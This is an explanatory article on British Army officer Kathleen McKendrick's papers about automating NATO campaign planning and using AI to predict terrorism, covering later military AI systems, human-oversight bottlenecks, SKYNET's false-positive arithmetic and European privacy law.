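# Kathleen McKendrick: British Army Career and Writing on Artificial Intelligence

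## Her career and how she came to write about AI

Kathleen (Kitty) McKendrick is a British Army officer and chartered engineer who wrote two papers on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2017 and 2019. In the first, a NATO conference paper, she looked at how far software could take over the planning of a military campaign. In the second, she asked whether governments could use AI to predict terrorism and under what conditions a liberal democracy should allow it. The second paper grew out of a fellowship at Chatham House, the London policy institute, which published it in August 2019.

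The papers are worth reading together mainly because McKendrick wrote them as a serving officer. She belonged to the kind of organisation that would use the systems she described, and she published work under her own name on both their military uses and the harm they could do. The footnotes to *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) cite public sources, such as a United Nations report on privacy, an independent review of how MI5 and the police handled the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, academic articles and newspaper stories, so her rank should not be taken as a sign of inside knowledge. She could add a practitioner's sense of which problems matter, but the papers still have to be judged on their arguments.

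### Training and service

Nearly everything publicly known about her career comes from an author's note at the end of the 2019 paper. She has a bachelor's degree in aeromechanical systems engineering from Cranfield University and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics and Political Science. She is a chartered engineer, a British professional title that requires both qualifications and proven competence in practice. By August 2019 she was a major, the rank between captain and lieutenant colonel. Majors typically command a company-sized unit or work on a headquarters staff.

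She served on operational tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. The note does not include the dates of the tours, her regiment or corps, or the jobs she did there, so there is little basis for tracing any particular argument in her papers to something she saw on tour.

McKendrick also taught counterterrorism to NATO personnel at the Centre of Excellence Defence Against Terrorism (COE-DAT) in Ankara. NATO accredits its centres of excellence, which are specialist schools and research bodies that member countries fund and staff. They are outside the chain of command, so COE-DAT teaches and publishes but does not run operations. Türkiye announced plans to set up the centre in 2003, and it was officially founded on 28 June 2005, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO counterterrorism center in Türkiye shares expertise with alliance*.

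The centre's recent programme gives some idea of the work, although she taught there years earlier. In June 2026 COE-DAT ran an online course on terrorism and the media, with 15 lecturers from six countries and 71 students from 18. The following week it held a course in Chisinau on protecting critical infrastructure, where seven speakers taught 46 participants from Moldova. It also publishes a refereed journal, *Defence Against Terrorism Review*. An instructor there explains counterterrorism to officers and officials from many countries with different laws, which is reasonable preparation for writing about it for a general policy audience.

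Her dates at COE-DAT are not public either, but she gave the centre as her affiliation on the 2017 conference paper, which suggests she was there in 2017 or shortly before.

### The Chatham House fellowship

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a charity that has worked on foreign policy and security since 1920. McKendrick worked in its International Security Department, now called the International Security Programme. The institute takes no positions, and her 2019 paper includes a notice that the opinions are the author's responsibility. The paper is therefore evidence of one officer's views, not of Chatham House or British Army policy.

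As a visiting research fellow, McKendrick came from outside Chatham House to do research there for a fixed period. She held the Chief of the General Staff's fellowship, which places a serving officer at the institute. The Chief of the General Staff is the head of the British Army.

The Army has continued the fellowship, and a later fellow's subject is very different from McKendrick's. According to Chatham House, Tim Chattell is a captain in the Royal Army Medical Corps and a former troop commander in a medical regiment, whose research covers relations between Türkiye and NATO since 2022. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, describes him as the youngest officer ever to hold the post and said he was due to deploy to Estonia with NATO forces in 2026. Though he is only one example, his research suggests that the fellowship has no set theme and that fellows can work outside their own branch's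 field. If the same was true in 2017, McKendrick probably chose AI as her subject herself.

Her author's note dates the fellowship to 2017–18. Other sources sometimes give 2018–19, probably because Chatham House did not publish the paper until 9 August 2019. Most of the web sources in the footnotes have an access date of 1 October 2018, a second group has 10 February 2019, and at least one has 31 July 2019, nine days before publication. Because so many of these dates are identical, they probably record when someone checked the links, and McKendrick may have read the material much earlier. They still show that work on the text continued for months after the fellowship year, but they give no reason to change the fellowship's dates.

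According to the paper's acknowledgements, James de Waal and Hannah Bryce of the International Security Department commented on early drafts, and Patricia Lewis, also of the department, oversaw the work and mentored McKendrick. McKendrick thanks Lorna Woods of the University of Essex for helping her to "get a grip on the legal aspects" of the topic, which suggests that the law was the part she had to learn. Woods then read the drafts critically, as did Andrew Jillions, serving lieutenant colonel Al Brown, and anonymous peer reviewers. Much of the paper's argument depends on its legal passages, which an engineer and soldier wrote with expert advice.

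### From campaign planning to terrorism

McKendrick does not explain in her introduction or author's note what drew her to AI, so any account of how she came to the subject has to be inferred from the order of the record. That order is slightly odd, because she wrote about planning military campaigns while attached to a counterterrorism school, then turned to AI and terrorism at Chatham House, where she apparently could have chosen another subject.

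The simplest reading is that her interest in AI came first and had little to do with terrorism. Such an interest would fit an engineer who had also seen how armies plan. She gained a second specialism in Ankara, and the fellowship gave her a year to combine the two. Her listed research interests, which are defence, security and "the application of artificial intelligence in military operations", support this reading a little. The last phrase describes the 2017 paper better than the 2019 one, which mostly concerns intelligence services, police forces and technology companies.

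In the 2019 paper, she used a definition of AI from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research. It lists abilities that would require intelligence in a person, including "reasoning and planning" and extracting knowledge and predictions from large and varied data. Reasoning and planning had been her subject in 2017, and she identified extracting knowledge and predictions as the relevant ability for the 2019 paper. The definition also suggests that her change of subject was more a move to another branch of the same technology than a change of field.

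Her Cranfield degree also seems to show in how she later frames counterterrorism. She describes it as "a problem of optimization", in which a state tries to protect most of its citizens while infringing their rights as little as possible. Engineers habitually look for the best trade-off under constraints, whereas a lawyer would be more likely to start from the rights and ask what could justify limiting them. People with no engineering background write this way too, however.

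Other explanations would fit the same facts. A call for conference papers may have prompted the 2017 work, or a superior may have suggested it. Students at COE-DAT may have been asking about AI before she wrote anything. The dates show the order of the two papers and of the two posts, but not whether any of them led to another.

### Publications, and where the record stops

Two publications are securely hers:

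- *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Operations Planning* (2017), in the meeting proceedings of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, the alliance's research body. She wrote it under her COE-DAT affiliation.
- *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (August 2019), a research paper of about 35 pages from Chatham House's International Security Department.

The 2017 paper was part of a conference, where she appears to have spoken. No other reliably dated talk can be traced to her.

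No reliable source connects a rank, post, article or talk after August 2019 to either "Kathleen" or "Kitty" McKendrick. Chatham House updated its web page for the paper on 25 November 2022 but did not indicate what had changed. The lack of later sources is weak evidence about her career, because many officers publish nothing once they return to ordinary postings. She may have been promoted, left the Army or carried on working with AI out of public view. "Major" is her rank at the last date for which there is evidence. Kathleen McInnis, an American defence analyst, has a similar name and overlapping interests, so her work is easy to credit to McKendrick by mistake.

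## The 2017 NATO paper on automating military planning

In her 2017 paper, written while she was at COE-DAT, McKendrick argued that AI's largest military potential may lie in headquarters rather than on the battlefield. She reasoned that a headquarters already does most of its work on computers and that NATO has already divided that work into specific tasks, whereas a robot vehicle has to interpret mud, smoke and people trying to fool it.

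She wrote about the operational level of command, between strategy and tactics, where a staff plans a whole campaign in a defined area. NATO staffs at this level follow the operations planning process to turn a political aim into a military plan. The alliance sets out the steps in a long manual, the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive (COPD).

McKendrick also cites work on other uses of automation, such as Cummings's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), which is mainly about drones and driverless vehicles. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, sorted reasoning into four levels: trained skills such as flying level, rules such as an emergency checklist, knowledge for cases that no rule fits, and expert judgement. Computers can do well at the first two, but people are better when uncertainty is high. Staff procedure involves a lot of rule-following, which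 supports McKendrick's thesis. But a campaign plan also has to work against an enemy who reacts, so Cummings's scheme suggests that software might fill in most of a plan and still be poor at judging which plan to choose.

McKendrick cites an article co-written by Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London. It predicted that AI would very soon profoundly affect how states conduct strategy and would disrupt the balance of power. In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*, Payne (2016) wrote that a machine could be a good strategist, but not any time soon, partly because strategy is creative. McKendrick could leave that question open because she asked whether software could do each small step, and left whatever needed creativity to the staff.

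### Counting the actions

McKendrick went through the planning process action by action and judged whether a machine could feasibly carry out each one autonomously. A slide accompanying the paper gives the results for the six phases.

| Planning phase | Actions | Judged feasibly autonomous | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Becoming aware of a crisis | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2. Appreciating the strategic situation | 41 | 13 | 32% |
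| 3. Analysing the mission and comparing courses of action | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| 4. Developing the plan | 63 | 33 | 52% |
| 5. Execution | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| 6. Transition | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Total | 238 | 106 | 45% |

The pattern is plausible because the share is highest in the first phase, when a staff mostly gathers and sorts information, and lowest in the second, when it has to interpret a political situation. Phases 3 and 4 contain 163 of the 238 actions, so the total mostly reflects her view of those two phases.

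She warned that the judgement is subjective. If she misjudged one action in ten, all in the same direction, the true share could be anywhere from about 34% to 55%. The paper also lists 50 sub-phases, but the slide's figures add up to 51. This small discrepancy matters little for the argument, though anyone repeating the exercise should start again from the directive.

The subjectivity comes from deciding where a task ends. For example, a staff may have to work out whether a force can reach its area of operations on time. The inputs are a list of units with their weights and locations, the date by which the commander needs each one, and the available ships, aircraft, ports and airfields. Software matches loads to transport, rejects any schedule that breaks a limit, such as the number of flights an airfield can handle in a day, and searches the rest for the one with the fewest late arrivals.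 It produces a timetable and a list of the units that will still be late. An officer then has to decide whether to accept the delay, leave a unit behind or ask governments for more aircraft. The task is a good candidate for automation if it ends with the timetable, but probably not if it includes the officer's decision.

The 45% figure also weights every action equally, whether it takes five minutes or a week. Even if all 238 actions took equally long and followed one another, and software did its 106 instantly, planning would still take 55% of the original time, making it only about 1.8 times faster. Any further gain would have to come from the actions left to people.

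Later academic work on automated planning cites her paper alongside much older projects, such as a deployment-planning assistant that the US Air Force's research laboratory described in 2001. Fazekas (2022) used almost the same title, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations Planning*, and asked whether current AI could do the job. In *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process*, a Lithuanian staff-course paper, Lastovka considered the question at the tactical level and described planning there as a structure of guidelines and templates, the same feature that made McKendrick think planning was suitable for automation. Her count is best used as a rough first guide to where to look, and it would be more useful if several planners scored the same list independently.

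### What headquarters use now

The general forecast has held up well. In April 2025, NATO's operational headquarters committed to using the Maven Smart System, a data and planning platform from the American company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, on 22 June 2026. It is now accredited for NATO's classified network. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, staff used it to automate the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses.

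American headquarters have gone further. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds, while people still choose the targets.

They also report the closest thing to a direct test of McKendrick's idea. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system and human planners each built courses of action for the same kind of problem. The software took less than a minute and assessors rated 97% of its solutions viable, compared with about 19 minutes and 48% for the human planners. The 97% figure is for one vendor's tool, and the vendor had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. The trial was a two-week sprint, and one operator called the output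 an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which is a much narrower test than whether a campaign would achieve its political aim.

Later reports also support McKendrick's practical complaints. She criticised armed forces for acquiring digital tools piecemeal. The United States is now consolidating its tools, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. McKendrick also saw cultural reticence as an obstacle. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, made a similar complaint in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* on 30 November 2026. He said that the generals and admirals are convinced, and that the resistance comes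 from officers of his own rank who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". David has a programme to promote, so he is not neutral, but CSET's *Coalition Operations*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that the main obstacles to such systems in coalitions are political or bureaucratic.

McKendrick recommended that staff learn to code. US Transportation Command took a somewhat different approach during the 2026 war with Iran, when technical experts worked alongside its operators and prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). This meets much of the same need, since the people who understand the problem can shape the tool, but it leaves the staff dependent on having the experts nearby.

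It is harder to say whether headquarters are the *largest* military use of AI, partly because headquarters and battlefield are no longer clearly separate. US forces used Maven for strikes on the first day of the campaign against Iran. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, describes a single interface that combines satellite images, drone feeds and intercepted signals, then generates targets and recommends weapons. McKendrick's distinction made more sense when planning software and targeting software were separate products.

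### How she thought it could go wrong

The first risk McKendrick describes is that people become the bottleneck once software can produce plans faster than officers can read them. The staff can then either check each plan properly and lose the speed, or approve it after a glance. If they choose speed, a person still signs the plan but contributes little judgement, and it becomes difficult to explain why the signature is needed.

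This is probably the most important argument in the paper, and current figures support it. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a CSET estimate that Maven could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and ten officers would have 36 seconds. The estimate is an upper limit for tactical decisions, so it does not describe how long a commander spends on a campaign plan, but it shows that having a person approve every decision may mean very little.

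Not everyone thinks this pressure should be resisted at McKendrick's level of command. *Strategic Centaurs*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, expects a drift towards "minotaur" warfare, in which machines direct people, because human involvement will look like a limiting factor. It accepts that this may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels but rejects it at the strategic level. That seems to leave too much to machines, because an operational plan determines where and against whom a force will fight for months, and an officer usually has time to read it.

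The next risk she identifies is that people will change how they work to suit a narrow system. If software works only with tidy inputs, staff have a reason to change their forms and then their procedures. Eventually they pay less attention to whatever does not fit a form, such as a local leader's pride or an ally's doubts. The Nellis trial is a small example of how this begins, because the vendor had to prepare the problem before the software could solve it. Such preparation is harmless unless planners begin to prefer problems that are easy to prepare.

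An adversary makes both problems worse. A state that accepts fewer limits can skip the human check and act sooner, which pressures its more careful rivals to do the same. This can happen even if neither side wants fully automated planning, as long as each believes the other will adopt it first.

McKendrick then considers the machines' values, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for arguing that a machine can be extremely capable without having goals that people would endorse. She worries that a system built to win wars would acquire doubtful values. If armed forces led the development of very capable AI, its goals might come from the aim of defeating opponents, and those goals could matter far beyond the war it was built for.

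So far the technology has developed differently, with armed forces adapting general-purpose civilian models. NATO's version of Maven can run models from companies such as Mistral and Meta, and the American version has used Anthropic's Claude. Richards and Arrington note that the Pentagon added a military edition of ChatGPT to its own platform in August 2026. Cummings came closer to anticipating this in 2017, by asking whether militaries might end up leasing critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook. McKendrick's concern still applies to how armed forces adapt these models and what they reward the models for, but the models' values now come first from a company's training process.

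Her final claim is that force becomes easier to use. Planning a campaign takes time and people, and the effort gives a government some opportunity to reconsider. If a staff can produce a workable plan in an afternoon, military action may look more attractive than slower alternatives. Drone Wars, citing Military Times, adds that Maven drafts an automated legal justification for each strike, which removes another task that used to slow the process. But there is no good evidence that planning software has made any government decide to fight. Leaders go to war for many reasons, and this claim is much harder to test than the one about bottlenecks.

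### Bans, and her 2018 comment

In 2017 McKendrick thought a ban on military AI was desirable in principle but hard to enforce. Planning software is especially hard to police through inspection. Cummings had pointed out that an armed drone's guidance system could be very similar to a delivery drone's. Military and civilian software overlap even more in a headquarters, since the model that drafts a military plan may also draft a company's sales report.

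She returned to the subject in a third publication, *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), a short Chatham House comment that the World Economic Forum republished. It is about lethal autonomous weapons rather than military AI in general, and its tone towards a ban is cooler. She argued that a machine has no moral agency, so it cannot make the assessments that the law of war demands, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. She concluded that existing law "already effectively prohibits the use of any such systems", meaning machines whose actions their users cannot predict. In her view, a new prohibition would add little and might discourage well-designed automation that helps people to follow the law.

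The two positions are compatible, since someone can want a general ban in principle and still think a particular treaty is pointless. But the 2018 argument has two weaknesses that her earlier paper helps to show.

Existing law is no easier to enforce than a ban. A rival that would ignore a new treaty for the sake of speed might ignore existing law for the same reason. Her comment relies heavily on "states which develop weapons responsibly", whereas the concern in the 2017 paper was states that do not.

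In the comment, she also treats the loss of control as something a state would do on purpose. She called the idea of "deliberately ceding responsibility to a machine" unrealistic, and defended a British definition of autonomy that critics considered absurdly demanding. It required a system to understand a commander's higher intent, and she thought such a system might never exist. The 2017 paper describes how people can hand over control without intending to, by keeping their formal role but gradually ceasing to exercise it. She briefly acknowledged this problem in 2018, noting that some systems overload their operators and leave them too little time to decide. A legal test based on deliberate transfer of responsibility would probably miss those cases.

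Evidence since given to a parliamentary group challenges her point about moral agency. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, David Whetham, a professor of ethics at King's College London, told the group that in his research autonomous weapons adhered more closely to British Army values than British soldiers did, without losing military effectiveness. McKendrick could reply that good behaviour in a study is not the same as responsibility, and that somebody must still answer for a wrongful death. That seems right, but if machines do behave better, the case for human control rests more on accountability than on results, and a hurried officer who approves everything provides little accountability.

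### Restraint while rivals race

McKendrick recommended that countries restrain their own use of military AI while preparing for rivals who do not. British policy has faced pressure for both. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems, which the UK Government welcomed in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024). By June 2026, the chief of the defence staff, Sir Richard Knighton, was urging the armed forces to keep up with new models every six months or faster. "If we don't, we'll lose," he said, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*.

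A state can prepare in some ways without giving up restraint. It can study how an opponent's automated staff would behave, practise against one in exercises and make sure its own headquarters still works when the network fails. Richards and Arrington worry about network failure because a small staff that depends on AI has fewer people to absorb a shock. NATO's use of Maven to play the opposing force is an example of this preparation.

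The conflict begins when the rival's advantage is speed. The only way to match it may then be to remove the human check, and a state that builds a fast, unchecked mode "just in case" will look to its opponents much like one that intends to use it. Knighton's timetable adds a related difficulty, because if a new model is out of date after six months, a four-month safety review uses up most of its useful life.

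How serious this is depends on the task. At Nellis the software took under a minute and the people took 19 minutes, so a planner who spent ten minutes checking the software's work would still finish well ahead of the unaided team. A campaign plan normally takes far longer, so an extra day of human review may matter little. In air defence or rapid targeting, the whole engagement can be over in ten minutes. McKendrick's two recommendations are therefore easiest to combine at the operational level, her subject in 2017, and become much harder to combine when the same software is used for decisions closer to the firing of weapons.

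## Whether AI can predict terrorism

McKendrick begins the technical half of her 2019 paper by noting that governments already try to predict terrorism. They deter attacks, for example by guarding buildings and threatening punishment, and deny people the means to attack through arrests, travel restrictions and work against recruitment. These measures use scarce staff and intrude on people's lives, so governments have to choose where and on whom to use them. That choice is a prediction, even when an officer makes it from experience. McKendrick therefore asks whether AI would make such choices more accurate.

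AI could also change whom the authorities examine. Investigators traditionally start from a known suspect or a partly discovered plot, and they can look at a person's data only if that person is linked to the case. Predictive AI uses machine-learning models to infer from data who or what is likely to be involved in a future event. It could search the routine activity of a whole population, including phone records, locations, purchases and social media posts, for people nobody suspects yet. This is attractive because the older method easily misses an attacker with no known associates. But the search is much harder, because almost everyone in the data is innocent.

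### Forecasting attacks and radicalization

McKendrick's examples cover the time and place of attacks, people's vulnerability to radicalization, and the identification of individual terrorists.

The simplest forecasts of when and where attacks will happen use the "aftershock effect", in which one attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, as happens with burglaries. McKendrick calls the results surprisingly accurate but gives no figures. Her more elaborate example is EMBERS, a system funded by US intelligence that combined several models to forecast events such as civil unrest and disease outbreaks. Its inputs included news feeds, Twitter, event pages and restaurant bookings. Good results in forecasting unrest are only weak evidence that AI can predict terrorism, since protests are far more common and their organisers usually advertise them.

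She also mentions PredictifyMe, a start-up that claimed in 2015 to predict suicide attacks with 72% accuracy from more than 170 data points. As she points out, nobody could check the claim, and the company later collapsed. Even if verified, the figure would mean little without a definition of a correct prediction. In a city with one attack a month, for example, a forecaster who says "no attack tomorrow" every day is right about 97% of the time.

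A later project, Raven Sentry, provides better evidence. American forces used it to forecast insurgent attacks on Afghan district and provincial centres, according to *The Weaponization of AI* (Pfaff, Deveraux and colleagues, 2025), a book from the NATO centre where McKendrick had taught. Analysts broke past attacks down into warning signs and trained a model on three databases of them. The model monitored 17 commercial sources of geospatial data, along with news and other public reports. It raised its estimate of the risk in dry weather above 40°F (about 4°C) with little moonlight, when attacks were more likely. It usually issued a warning only when it found several anomalies together, and analysts then compared the warning with other intelligence.

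By October 2020 the analysts put Raven Sentry's accuracy at about 70%. In tests covering more than 41 insurgent events in five provinces, it usually gave over 48 hours' warning. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who took part in the project, wrote the account and gives no count of false alarms with these results. The team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening. One sample warning covered 12 days, and where attacks are frequent, some warnings of that length will come true by chance. Still, Raven Sentry suggests that AI can help to forecast attacks during a war when it has a short list of targets and 18 years of data to learn from, both of which police in a peaceful city lack.

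On radicalization, McKendrick describes the Redirect Method, a project of Google's sister company Jigsaw. It identifies users of video sites who may be susceptible to Islamic State propaganda and directs them to videos that argue against it. She reports no results, but mistakes do little harm, since a person wrongly selected only sees an unwanted video. A model with many false alarms might be good enough for this but unfit for deciding whom the police should search.

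### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare events

McKendrick's main example of identifying individuals is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. She dates the program to 2007, but the leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) are dated 5 June 2012. The NSA had metadata from about 55 million phones. Metadata shows when and where someone uses a phone and whom they contact, but not what they say.

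The analysts began with seven phones that they believed couriers used. They turned the phone records into 80 measurements, such as travel and incoming calls. They held back one courier phone at a time, trained a model on the rest, and tested whether it could tell that phone from 100,000 random ones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. They set the model to find half of the people sought, a recall of 50%. At that setting its false positive rate, the share of uninvolved people wrongly flagged, was 0.18%. This fell to 0.008% after the analysts added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier".

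McKendrick calculates that a false positive rate of 0.008% would mean some 15,000 people wrongly flagged. She applies the rate to Pakistan's whole population, then approaching 200 million, but SKYNET scored only 55 million phones, which would mean 4,400 false positives. That is still a lot of people, so the correction does little to weaken her argument.

An investigator most needs to know the model's precision, the share of flagged people who are actually couriers. This depends on how many couriers there were, which is not public. If there were 100, to take an illustrative figure, the model would find 50 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 other people, giving a precision of 50 out of 4,450, or about 1%. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives a calculated total of about 99,000 false positives at the earlier error rate. The table shows how the result changes with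 the assumptions, keeping recall at 50%.

| Assumed couriers | False positive rate | Couriers found | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 50 | 55 | 48% |

Precision is low because couriers are rare. Searching more innocent people adds false alarms without adding couriers to find. With 100 couriers, there are about 550,000 other phones for each one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than hits. In a group of 5,500 people that included the same 100 couriers, the model would still find about 50 of them and would wrongly flag fewer than one person on average. This is a strong argument for the older method of starting from known suspects, which keeps the group small.

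On these figures, the proportion of couriers would be about 6,000 times as high on SKYNET's list as in the full set of phones, which supports McKendrick's view that seemingly harmless data can have predictive value. She also recognises that the model "was not effective in its own right".

However, these error rates are unreliable. There were only seven known courier phones, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall by 14 percentage points, and 0.008% of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model.

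The NSA also ran the model on all 55 million phones. Six of the 100 highest scorers were already surveillance targets, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. That is encouraging, but a surveillance target is not necessarily a courier. One of the top scorers worked for Al Jazeera, and the NSA had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well move much like a courier. The slides describe an experiment and contain no evidence that a high score led to a drone strike, despite Privacy International's headline.

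### Other reasons prediction is hard

Because terrorism is rare, a model also has few examples to learn from, and those examples go out of date as terrorists change tactics. McKendrick adds that people play many roles in terrorism and come to them by different routes, so no list of signs can reliably identify someone as a terrorist or rule them out.

Her calculation about converts shows that a real statistical pattern can be useless for prediction. Converts to Islam were over-represented among people involved in Islamist terrorism in Britain between 1998 and 2015. Yet fewer than three in 10,000 male converts had a terrorism conviction, so police who investigated all of them would look at over 3,300 men for each one convicted. They would still miss the more than 90% of convicted terrorists who were not male converts.

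Better data might help, but the agencies' data is incomplete. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, can intercept only some of the communications entering or leaving the country and analyse only a small share of those. Foreign companies do not reliably answer requests for data. Companies also close accounts that would interest investigators. Before the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, one platform had closed 11 accounts linked to one of the attackers. A parliamentary committee later identified an exchange in one of those accounts as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack.

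McKendrick writes that "more data builds better models", but she also cites a RAND analyst who observed that gains in predictive power tend to diminish. Both can be true if the new data contains something the old data did not. SKYNET would probably have improved little with more of the same phone records, but it might have improved a lot with data on more confirmed couriers.

She also worries about commercial tools that nobody has tested properly. A 2013 review of the software American courts and prisons use to assess offenders found very few studies of whether it worked, and the developers had often done those studies themselves. An analysis of one such tool, COMPAS, found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants. An average accuracy figure can hide such a difference, so McKendrick wants evaluators to measure errors separately for each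 group.

Feedback can make bias worse. When predictive policing software sends officers to an area, they record more crime because they are there to see it. Those records go back into the software, which then rates the area as more dangerous. Something similar could happen in counterterrorism if investigators watch one community more closely and then train a model on the resulting convictions.

People can also deliberately cause models to make mistakes. McKendrick cites experiments in which small changes to an image, barely visible to a person, led software to classify a panda as a gibbon. Human checking is only a limited safeguard, because no analyst can verify a pattern across millions of records by hand.

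McKendrick's proposed remedies are also difficult to combine. Testing a model before use requires leaving it unchanged long enough to measure it, but a model has to keep changing if terrorists do. She would accept a less adaptable model for the sake of fairness, but that model could be much less useful when tactics change quickly.

### The evidence since 2019

McKendrick concluded that her examples "hint at the possibilities, rather than providing any credible proof of concept", which was a fair reading in 2019. The closest thing to a success in her paper is an experimental algorithm that, according to a footnote, marked the Manchester bomber as worth closer investigation before he attacked in 2017, though this did not lead anyone to stop him.

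*The (Non) Deus-Ex Machina*, a 2021 journal article that cites McKendrick, also found expectations of machine learning in counterterrorism unrealistic. It attributed this partly to developers who sideline terrorism experts. Raven Sentry's relative success is consistent with that explanation, since experienced analysts and Afghan partners chose its warning signs.

In two recent British cases, people had noticed the attacker but the system failed to respond adequately, a problem that better prediction would not solve. Anderson (2025), in *Lessons for Prevent*, examined the murder of the MP Sir David Amess in 2021 and the killing of three girls in Southport in 2024. Both attackers had been in contact with Prevent, the government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. The Southport attacker had been referred three times, according to Counter Terror Business' *Home Office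 report makes recommendations for Prevent* (2025). The Home Office accepts in its *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' Report* (2026) that the cases exposed failings. However, the government commissioned Anderson's review because the attackers had been in contact with Prevent, so it cannot show how many attackers go unnoticed.

Anderson found no clear ideology behind the Southport attack, so a system trained only on people with terrorism convictions might have been unlikely to flag the attacker.

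Governments are nonetheless using more AI in counterterrorism. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026) lists surveillance, threat detection and border management among the growing uses. There is little public evidence of how accurate these systems are. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since the ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, notes that states often test and use systems for identifying individuals without the public knowing. States could therefore have accurate or inaccurate models that the public doesn't know about.

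Some published accuracy figures measure how well a model classifies past attacks. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, Lowrance and Pfaff cite a Peruvian study whose best model correctly identified the region of an attack 89.54% of the time and its type 90.41% of the time. Predicting whether an attack will occur is a very different and harder task, because the study's database of past attacks leaves out all the days and people with no attack to record.

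### Whether newer AI changes the rarity problem

Today's models can read messages in almost any language, summarise conversations and compare many kinds of record, none of which SKYNET did. They may also have chatbot conversations to analyse, which could reveal more about intent than phone metadata. The ICCT describes how the man who went to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II had created a chatbot companion. But many harmless people also write about violence, and terrorists are still just as rare.

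Lowrance and Pfaff propose a layered system in which separate models each monitor one source, such as financial transactions or travel records, and pass their warnings to a generative AI model that looks for a plot across all of them. They have not tested it, but a second check could remove many false positives. Suppose one applied to SKYNET's 4,450 flagged people kept 80% of the couriers and only 1% of the others. That would leave 40 couriers and 44 innocent people, raising precision from about 1% to 48%, although the system would now miss 60 of the 100 couriers.

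The calculation works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and often it may not. The journalist who travels like a courier probably also phones militants and pays local contacts, so phone, travel and financial models could all flag him for the same innocent reason.

Lowrance and Pfaff acknowledge that confirmed examples of terrorist activity are scarce, and suggest using artificial examples or models that detect unusual behaviour. Artificial examples mostly reflect what their makers already believe about terrorists, and unusual behaviour is much more common than dangerous behaviour. Some attacks also leave little time for detection. A 2008 study they cite found that loosely organised attackers began planning about 15 days beforehand, compared with 92 days for groups with more deliberate strategies.

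The biggest practical change is probably that a language model could quickly and cheaply go through the records of all 4,450 people flagged, whereas investigating them by hand would occupy a large team for months. To do this well, the model would need much more than metadata, perhaps including private messages and bank records. On the earlier assumption, 4,400 of the people whose records it read would be innocent.

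## When prediction would be legitimate

In the second half of her 2019 paper, McKendrick argues that a liberal democracy could, under certain conditions, lawfully search the records of millions of innocent people for a few terrorists. She argues that current law sets the wrong conditions because it mostly limits which data an agency may have and does too little to regulate how the agency uses it.

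### The European test

She takes her legal test from the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which applies EU law. The Convention still binds the UK, and EU law did when she was writing. Under both, a state's intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as preventing terrorism, and be necessary and proportionate.

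A measure is necessary if it helps to achieve the aim and restricts rights no more than the alternatives would. It is proportionate if its benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights. A model that flagged people at random would not be necessary, because it would not help to achieve the aim. A model that worked could still be disproportionate if it exposed thousands of innocent people to investigation for every plot it uncovered.

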